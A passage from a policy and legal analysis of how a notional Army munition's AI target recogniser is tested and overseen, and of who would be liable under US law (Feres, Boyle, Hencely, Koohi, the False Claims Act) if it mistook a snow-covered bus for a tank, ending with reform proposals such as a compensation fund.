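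Warren and Norcross asked for the reports to be restored and wanted answers by 26 August. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) covered their demand at the end of that month, and the Department does not appear to have restored the links since. The Department has also blocked the release of GAO's 2026 report on the F-35 fighter (POGO, *The Bunker*, 2026). If this continues, outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether the smaller office is missing faults.

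### Outside firms, government test sets and shared laboratories

The Army could get the munition's recogniser checked in other ways. Each raises the same practical questions.

| Who checks | Who pays | Who sees the model | Who can stop fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service testers and DOT&E | The government | Testers, as far as the contract allows | The approving officials; DOT&E can withhold approval of a test plan |
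| An outside firm hired by the Army | The programme or a shared Army budget | The firm, which may compete with the supplier | The approving officials |
| A government office with a secret test set | The government | Possibly nobody, if the model stays sealed | The approving officials, unless the contract makes a pass compulsory |
| A shared laboratory | A central budget, the programme, or both | Laboratory staff | The approving officials |
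| A third-party assurer | Often the company under review | The assurer, under a confidentiality agreement | The assurer, but only if a law or contract requires its certificate |

The Army set up Project Linchpin to give its programmes shared access to AI services from outside vendors, including data labelling, model training and testing. A small programme office could buy a competent test through it without hiring its own specialists. But a firm that tests one recogniser may be selling another, or may hope to work with the supplier later. The law restricts DOT&E's use of advice on a system from companies that helped develop it. An Army contract for test services would need a similar rule, and a requirement that the firm send its full results to others in the government as well as the programme manager.

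Testing on government-held images avoids much of the argument over trade secrets. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has long tested face-recognition software by having companies submit sealed programs, which it runs on images the companies do not have. The Army could test recognisers the same way, but it would have to limit the number of attempts. If a supplier submitted 50 versions, each with a true error rate of 2%, and the Army tested them on 1,000 images, the best would show an error rate of about 1% by luck alone, assuming the versions' errors were independent. A secret test set also would not show how the munition behaves in a dive, or expose a backdoor whose trigger is not in the images.

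Shared laboratories mainly give suppliers access to test equipment. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a central repository of test facilities, including university and commercial ones, along with regional test hubs. A small supplier could then use a range or simulator that it could never afford to build, but renting out the equipment would not in itself make a laboratory an independent judge of the results.

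The main danger with third-party assurers is that the company under review chooses and pays its reviewer. In Gujarat, India, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy for this problem in pollution control by changing the rules for auditors at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. Plants usually hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above. Under the new rules, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks. They were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several rules together, so it does not isolate the effect of payment, and measuring smoke from a chimney is easier than judging a neural network. It still suggests a sensible design for weapons, in which integrators pay into a fund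 and the government assigns the assurer and repeats some of its tests.

These arrangements could make an independent office's work cheaper, but none replaces its right to report bad news directly to Congress.

### The Coons and Reed bill and the 2027 defence act

The bill by Coons and Reed would greatly expand DOT&E's role by requiring it to ensure that autonomous weapons and AI capabilities work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies, regardless of a programme's purchasing route or whether it is on the oversight list. This would close the middle-tier gap for the munition.

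Coons and Reed (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would also write a version of the Directive 3000.09 reviews into law, with some important changes:

- The first review would come before prototyping, and not only before formal development.
- The reviews would cover AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons. On a plain reading, this includes the recogniser in the version of the munition where an operator picks each target.
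- An approval would last three years and would extend to any "substantially similar variant", a phrase as open to argument for a retrained model as the directive's "substantially differ".
- The under secretary for research and engineering would do the verifying in place of the directive's three officials, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding.

The last change could make the review less independent. The current under secretary, Emil Michael, is one of the Department's strongest advocates of speed.

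The bill would also exempt many supervised defensive weapons from both its testing rules and its reviews, although the directive's testing rules could still apply. It calls for an "appropriate understanding" of how developers make AI but does not require suppliers to hand over training records.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the bill into its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act and added a central store of reports on failures and near misses. The same draft would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, the command's leader would be the main operational test authority for those systems. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* quotes a clause giving the commander "all functions" relating to them. Someone eager to field a system could therefore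 also run its trials, which would make DOT&E's outside view more valuable.

Neither the bill nor the committee's draft is law. The version the House passed leaves the Pentagon more discretion over its policy on autonomous weapons. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in favor of bringing its committee's version to the floor, but that was fewer votes than needed. POGO (2026) reported that, as of 18 September, the two chambers were about to negotiate a final text. They do not appear to have released one by early December. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

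Passing the provisions would also not guarantee that DOT&E could carry them out. The 2026 defence act already requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. But the Department's 2027 budget request cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. Congress also directed DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation was affecting its tests, and by May 2026 the office had missed that deadline.

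## Who is liable when the model fails

If testers miss a fault, nobody may notice it until the weapon hurts somebody. The victims can then sue, and a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to look for faults before it sells the weapon. In the United States, several legal rules make it unlikely that the company will have to pay, though a Supreme Court ruling in April 2026 weakened one of them.

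Suppose the Army launches the notional munition during a war abroad, in the mode where it selects its own targets. It is snowing, and the recogniser labels a bus as a tank. The explosion kills a civilian passenger, injures an American soldier at a nearby checkpoint and destroys an Army truck. Investigators later learn that the upstream supplier had measured a 20% error rate in snow and told nobody, and that the integrator had never asked.

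### The injured soldier and the Feres doctrine

The soldier cannot sue the Army. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the government for many civil wrongs, such as negligence. But in *Feres v. United States* (1950) the Supreme Court held that the act does not cover injuries "incident to" military service. The Court has justified the rule partly on the grounds that service members already receive disability and death benefits, and partly on the grounds that lawsuits might harm military discipline.

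Lower courts apply the Feres doctrine very broadly. In 2021 a civilian government employee, distracted by her phone, drove into Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck and killed him as he rode home from his base for lunch. The courts dismissed his widow's suit, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it. Justice Sotomayor (2025), in *Beck v. United States*, agreed that the doctrine is hard to justify and produces "deeply unfair results", but left it to Congress to change. The doctrine would certainly also cover a soldier at a checkpoint in a war.

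Feres does not protect companies, so the soldier can sue the integrator, the subcontractor and the upstream supplier under state law, which generally makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products. The companies rely mainly on the government contractor defense.

### The three conditions in Boyle

*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) arose after a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia and its pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required one that opened outward. The Supreme Court reasoned that a jury that held the manufacturer liable for building what the government chose would in effect overrule that choice. Federal law therefore preempts, or displaces, state law in such cases.

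A company gets this protection for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the company warned the government of dangers in using the equipment that the company knew about and the government did not.

According to Water Online (2022), the first two conditions make sure that a government officer considered the design feature in question, and the third makes sure that the manufacturer does not hide what it knows. An official could see from a drawing which way the hatch opened. The equivalent feature of the recogniser is its tendency to misidentify a snow-covered bus as a tank, which does not appear in any drawing.

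### Whether a performance target is a precise specification

The Army's contract might require the recogniser to label fewer than 1 bus in 100 as a tank. That requirement lets the companies choose the network's design, the training images and the labelling rules.

Courts have tended to find such targets insufficient. Thousands of people have sued makers of a firefighting foam whose chemicals polluted drinking water. In 2022 the federal judge overseeing those cases ruled that the military's specification for the foam was not reasonably precise because it was only a "performance spec", as Carrier Management (2022) reports. The specification required chemicals called fluorocarbon surfactants but did not say which, although chemists knew of more than a hundred when the military first wrote it, according to Sive, Paget & Riesel's *PFAS Litigation Update Court Denies Summary Judgment to AFFF Manufacturers*.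 Judge Jerry Smith of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, likewise found specifications too imprecise in a suit against an Army Corps of Engineers contractor over flooding in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina.

In an even closer comparison from Boyle, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only how much it must cool. The maker can fulfil the contract and still add a safety feature that state law requires, so the two duties do not conflict and state law applies. Similarly, an integrator told only to keep errors below 1% could have trained the recogniser on more snow scenes.

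The integrator might reply that the Army approved one exact file of weights and recorded its hash, but a hash only identifies the file and does not show that an official considered buses in snow. The integrator would have a stronger defense with a test report that listed the error rate in snow and an Army decision to accept that rate. That decision would be the kind of trade-off that Boyle protects, and it would help if the three officials in the senior review had seen the figure. The defense should also be strong where the Army dictated the feature that caused the harm, for instance by ordering a low score threshold so that the munition would miss fewer tanks.

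Testing by the military does not by itself protect a contractor from liability. When soldiers sued 3M over earplugs that they said had damaged their hearing, the company answered that it had developed them at the military's request and to the military's "own specifications and testing", according to the Star Tribune's *Judge rules against key 3M defense in earplug lawsuit*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida rejected this defense for lack of evidence in its 2020 ruling, *In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation*. 3M agreed in 2023 to pay about $6 billion to settle the claims.

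### What it means for a recogniser to conform

A badly made hardware part can depart from a sound design. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* notes that lower courts have struggled with whether Boyle protects companies against claims over such manufacturing defects. The problem nearly disappears for a recogniser, because every munition can carry an identical copy of the weights. A copy would depart from the design only if something altered it, such as a compression program that damaged it or a patch the supplier sent without notice.

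It is hard to tell whether a model meets a statistical target. One attack on a bus does not breach a limit of 1%, which allows some mistakes. If the munition attacked 6 buses in 200 encounters, the soldier's lawyers would have a better case, because a recogniser with a true error rate of 1% would make at least 6 such mistakes less than 2% of the time. The integrator could answer that those encounters took place in snow and the contract's limit applied only to dry country. That may win the argument about conformity, but it would weaken the integrator's argument that the specification was precise, because it would mean admitting that the Army specified nothing about snow.

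### Whether the third condition rewards ignorance

The third condition covers only dangers the company knew about. The integrator did not know about the recogniser's errors in snow, so it had nothing to disclose and met the condition. If it had paid for a snow test and kept the result to itself, it would have lost the defense.

Some invented figures show the incentive. Say a snow test costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a serious fault, which would cost $3 million to fix. Looking for the fault then costs the integrator on average

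$0.2 million + 10% × $3 million = $0.5 million

If it does not look, assume that an existing fault has a 50% chance of causing an accident with claims of $20 million, and let d be the chance that the defense defeats those claims. The expected cost is

10% × 50% × $20 million × (1 − d) = $1 million × (1 − d)

Testing is cheaper for the company if it has no legal defense, but once d is above 50%, not testing is cheaper. The company could also test and report a bad result to the Army, which would preserve the defense but might lose the sale.

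The incentive to stay ignorant of faults is real but probably weaker for a learned component than for a helicopter hatch. An integrator must meet all three conditions of the government contractor defense. If the first usually isn't met for a model, the defense is unlikely to succeed, and ignorance does little to help the integrator. The government's testers may find the fault anyway, and state law can treat failure to run an obvious test as negligence.

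The upstream supplier has a much weaker defense because it knew about the errors in snow. It may also have sold the recogniser to many customers as a standard product, and Boyle gives little protection to what the Supreme Court called "stock" models. The defense is therefore strongest for the company that knew least about the model and weakest for the supplier, which could most easily have prevented the accident. That would be a sensible result if the soldier could find the supplier, prove what it knew and collect damages.

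The soldier might also claim that the companies should have warned the troops directly. Mondaq's *Federal Court Says I Can't Hear You To 3M Company's Efforts* explains that the contractor must then also show that the government stopped it from warning users or required warnings that conflicted with state law. A supplier that sent a generic model card and said nothing about snow would struggle to show either.

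### What the Supreme Court changed in Hencely v. Fluor

Until 2026, the integrator had another protection in much of the country. An exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act keeps the government immune from claims arising from "combatant activities" in wartime. The exception does not mention contractors, but several appeals courts extended it to those working under military command in combat.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that extension by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan built a bomb at the base and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. The Fourth Circuit nevertheless barred Hencely's suit because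 it arose from combat.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, held that a contractor is protected only if the military ordered or authorised the conduct at issue. He read Boyle as covering only contractors whom the government told "to do the very thing" that led to the suit. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that the ruling also overrides the broader tests used by the D.C. and Third Circuits.

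The claim of the soldier at the checkpoint is therefore no longer barred just because the harm occurred in war. A court has to determine whose decision caused the harm. Although the Army decided to launch the munition in snow, it did not decide to leave snow out of the training data. However, Hencely concerned services at a base rather than the design of a weapon, and Boyle still applies to equipment.

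In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft*, families of Marines killed by an American Maverick missile in the 1991 Gulf War sued its manufacturer, claiming among other things that Hughes had made and tested it negligently. A federal court in California dismissed the case in 1993. The families would have a stronger argument today, because a manufacturer whose missile departs from the government's design seems to be in a similar position to Fluor, which departed from the government's instructions. But the government could still ask a court to exclude secret evidence about the missile.

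Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that trials like Hencely's would put military decisions before juries. Fluor planned to blame the Army, which cannot be a defendant, and the trial could require secret documents and testimony from commanders. The munition's integrator would surely blame the Army too, arguing that nobody should have launched in a snowstorm. In states where each wrongdoer is liable for the full damages, the integrator could have to pay the Army's share.

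A contractor may also have to go through a full trial before it can appeal a ruling that rejects its defense. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on a related defense, for contractors who carry out the government's valid orders. Manfredi (2026), in *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*, reports that the Court treated it as a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit, so a company that loses on it before trial must wait until after the trial to appeal. If courts treat the Boyle defense the same way, more companies will probably settle.

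### The foreign civilian and Koohi

The dead passenger's family has a much weaker legal position. It cannot sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which excludes claims arising from combat or from injuries abroad. The Defense Department can make condolence payments, but the family has no right to one.

The closest precedent on contractors' liability is *Koohi v. United States* (1992). On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the computerised Aegis air defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives of some of the victims sued the government for negligence and the makers of Aegis for design defects. In a related suit, *Nejad v. United States*, the families of four passengers named 12 contractors that had supplied the ship or its systems, according to Judge Tashima.

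Judge Stephen Reinhardt, writing for the Ninth Circuit, ruled against the relatives in Koohi. He held that in combat neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of care to people against whom the military directs authorized force. The government's immunity did not depend on whether the missiles "turn out to be 'smart' or dumb" or on whether the crew had made a mistake.

He gave three reasons for keeping tort law out of combat. Fear of lawsuits might make troops too cautious. War has so many innocent victims that it would make little sense to compensate only those hurt by negligence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for acting to save their own lives.

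These reasons apply better to a crew with minutes to decide than to a data firm that labels pictures over several months, because more careful labelling does not make a soldier hesitate. But a supplier afraid of lawsuits might raise the score threshold so far that the munition fails to recognize real tanks, and American troops could die.

It is uncertain how much of Koohi survives Hencely. The family could argue that the military never decided what training data the supplier used. The companies could reply that the Army chose to attack in that area, and that Hencely was an American soldier to whom Fluor clearly owed some care. The munition's autonomy also complicates the case, because people on the Vincennes decided to fire at that aircraft, whereas nobody here chose to direct force at the bus. A court might say that the commander authorised whatever the munition attacked, or that no authorised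 decision covered attacking a bus.

The Supreme Court has closed another route for foreign victims. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in American courts over certain violations of international law. In 2024 a jury ordered the military contractor CACI to pay $42 million under the statute to three men tortured at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in a case against Cisco that courts may not create new claims under the statute. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains that this leaves at most the offences recognised in the eighteenth century, such as piracy. The Fourth Circuit then ordered the dismissal of the men's case in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026). The change matters less for accidents than for torture, since a mistaken strike on a bus would probably never have qualified.

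### The Army's claim against the integrator

The Army has lost a munition and a truck. Because it has a contract with the integrator, it does not need tort law, but it must show that the integrator breached the contract. If the contract limited errors only in dry terrain, a failure in snow is not a breach.

Even if the contractor clearly breached the contract, the government may not recover the cost of the truck. Once the government accepts equipment, it can usually reject it later only for fraud, gross mistakes or latent defects, which are faults that a reasonable inspection would not have found. A backdoor would probably count as a latent defect, but poor performance in snow might not if the Army could have tested for it. The government has also long acted as its own insurer. Standard clauses relieve contractors of liability for damage that defective equipment does to other government property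 after acceptance, unless the company's managers acted in bad faith or committed wilful misconduct. For expensive items, normally those costing more than $100,000 each, the relief also covers damage to the item itself.

A written warranty can give the Army further protection, such as requiring the contractor to repair or replace faulty munitions for two years. For a machine-learning component, a useful warranty would list the conditions it covers, set a maximum error rate for each and require retraining within a fixed time. The integrator can safely promise this only if its supplier has made the same promise.

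Secrecy can also defeat the government's claims. In a long dispute over the cancelled A-12 stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that when a court cannot examine a valid defense without exposing state secrets, it should generally leave both sides where they stand, so the government and the contractors each kept the money they already had.

### Disclaimers along the contract chain

The upstream supplier probably licenses the recogniser "as is" under its ordinary terms. Such terms typically exclude indirect losses, cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees and require the customer to cover claims arising from its use of the product. Courts usually enforce them between businesses, though not always when the supplier has committed fraud or been grossly negligent.

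The terms do not bind the soldier, who signed nothing and can sue the supplier directly. But if the soldier wins, the supplier can ask the subcontractor to reimburse it. The disclaimers therefore determine only which company bears the loss.

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, allows the government to indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous" risks by paying claims above their insurance. A senior official has to approve the indemnity, and the contract has to define the risk. The indemnity can extend to subcontractors if the government agrees, but it excludes wilful misconduct or bad faith by the company's principal officials. A warhead explosion easily counts as an unusually hazardous risk. A recognition model's mistake counts only if the contract describes the risk that way, and an official who approved that description would find it hard to claim later that the risk was unforeseen.

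Without such a promise, the integrator is unlikely to recover money from the government. The Supreme Court held in 1977 that Feres also bars a contractor from passing a service member's claim on to the government. CACI had asked the United States to cover its Abu Ghraib judgment, but the Fourth Circuit never decided that request because the dismissal made it moot.

Suppose the soldier wins $10 million from the integrator. The integrator's subcontract caps the subcontractor's liability at $2 million, and the supplier's licence caps the supplier's liability at $300,000. The table shows who bears the loss, in millions of dollars.

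| Outcome | Soldier | Integrator or its insurer | Subcontractor | Upstream supplier | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyle protects every company | 10.0, less military benefits | 0 | 0 | 0 | Benefits only |
| The integrator loses and has no indemnity | 0 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | Benefits only |
| The integrator loses, with $5 million of insurance and an indemnity above that | 0 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 3.0, plus benefits |

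The supplier, which caused the fault and knew about it, pays 3% at most. The integrator may also have no insurance for this accident, because ordinary liability policies commonly exclude war. If the integrator recovers the cost by charging more on later contracts, taxpayers pay for the accident.

### False test evidence

A company that misstates test results faces much greater risks. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, or causes someone else to, is liable for three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so the act partly offsets the incentive to stay ignorant under Boyle. An insider can sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15% and 30% of the proceeds. If false test scores made the recogniser worth $10 million less than the Army paid, the company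 could owe $30 million plus penalties, and an engineer who sued could receive up to $9 million of the $30 million.

The act can reach an upstream supplier that never dealt with the government. In 2018 the Japanese company Toyobo paid $66 million to settle allegations that it had hidden how quickly its Zylon fibre weakened in bulletproof vests, which other firms made and sold. The same year 3M, without admitting liability, paid $9.1 million over claims that it had not disclosed defects in the earplugs it sold to the military. It later paid far more to the people who used them.

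An integrator that drops four smoky trials and says so may have made a questionable judgment, but not necessarily a false statement, and the Army can recalculate the error rate. If the integrator instead claims that the munition made two errors in all its trials, that statement is false. The government must also show that the falsehood mattered to its decision to pay. The Supreme Court said in 2016 that if the government knew the truth and kept paying, that is strong evidence that the falsehood didn't matter. A Department that prizes speed might well keep paying. The supplier's silence about snow may not count as fraud unless its contract required the test results or its other statements were misleading without them.

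### What courts have not decided

No published American ruling appears to have applied Boyle to the behaviour of a trained model in a weapon. Apart from precision, several points are open:

- Courts disagree about when software counts as a product, which affects whether the soldier must prove negligence.
- Nobody knows whether a court would treat the supplier's knowledge as the integrator's own under the third condition, especially if the integrator had chosen not to ask.
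- A court has yet to decide whether approval of a model covers a retrained version, or whether the Army's continued use of a model with a known fault amounts to approving the fault.
- It is unclear how a soldier could prove a defect in a network when the weights are a trade secret and the trial results are classified.

The last problem may decide most cases. A plaintiff could inspect the wreck to show that an escape hatch opened outward. To show that a recogniser was defective, the soldier's experts would need the weights, the images from the flight and probably the training records. Even the integrator may have no right to some of these, and a supplier that kept poor records would have little to hand over.

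### Proposals for reform

Strict liability would make a company pay for harm from a defective model even if it had been careful. Congress would have to override Boyle to apply strict liability fully to weapons. Companies would no longer benefit from being unaware of defects, since they would have to pay whether or not they knew. But if only the integrator were liable, the supplier would still have little reason to improve its data. The rule would work better if the supplier could not disclaim its share of the liability.

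Mandatory disclosure would be a smaller change. Congress could grant the contractor defense only to companies that had run an agreed set of tests and given the results to the government. The third condition would then, in effect, cover dangers the tests would have revealed as well as those the company already knew about. The supplier in the example would have to report its 20% error rate or lose the defense. A company could still satisfy the rule by submitting a long report that no one in the government reads.

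Compulsory insurance would ensure there was money to pay victims, and an insurer might ask for the training records before setting a price. The SAFETY Act of 2002 offers a model. It requires sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology to carry insurance and limits their liability to the amount of coverage. But insurers have almost no data on accidents with machine-learning components in weapons, so early prices would be largely guesswork.

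Finally, the government could pay victims itself, without a finding of fault. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that countries should be liable for serious harm by autonomous weapons even when nobody has committed a crime. This is the only proposal that would reliably help the passenger's family, and it has precedents. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner, without admitting liability. In 2019 Congress provided payments for some military medical malpractice that Feres keeps out of court. But if the government paid for everything, companies would have no more reason to be careful than they do now, so it would need a right to recover money from a company at fault.

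The main objection to greater liability is that suppliers would leave. Boyle was based on the argument that manufacturers exposed to liability would refuse to sell to the government or charge much more. After Hencely, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defense contractors were likely to reconsider their risks and prices. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* (2026) says the ruling weakens defenses contractors have long relied on. A commercial AI company that earns little from the military could easily decide that supplying one munition is not worth the legal risk.

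Some evidence supports this fear. Several American vaccine makers left the market in the 1980s as lawsuits mounted. Congress responded by creating a fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault. Manufacturers stayed, and victims had a simpler way to get compensation.

A similar fund for weapons might not cost much per unit. If one munition in 10,000 caused a claim of $10 million, the average cost would be $1,000 each, or 1% of the price of a $100,000 munition. Pooling the risk matters because a small supplier could not survive a single claim of that size. The fund could also charge less to suppliers that showed low error rates in snow than to those that had never measured them, which would give suppliers a reason to run the test before anyone was hurt.
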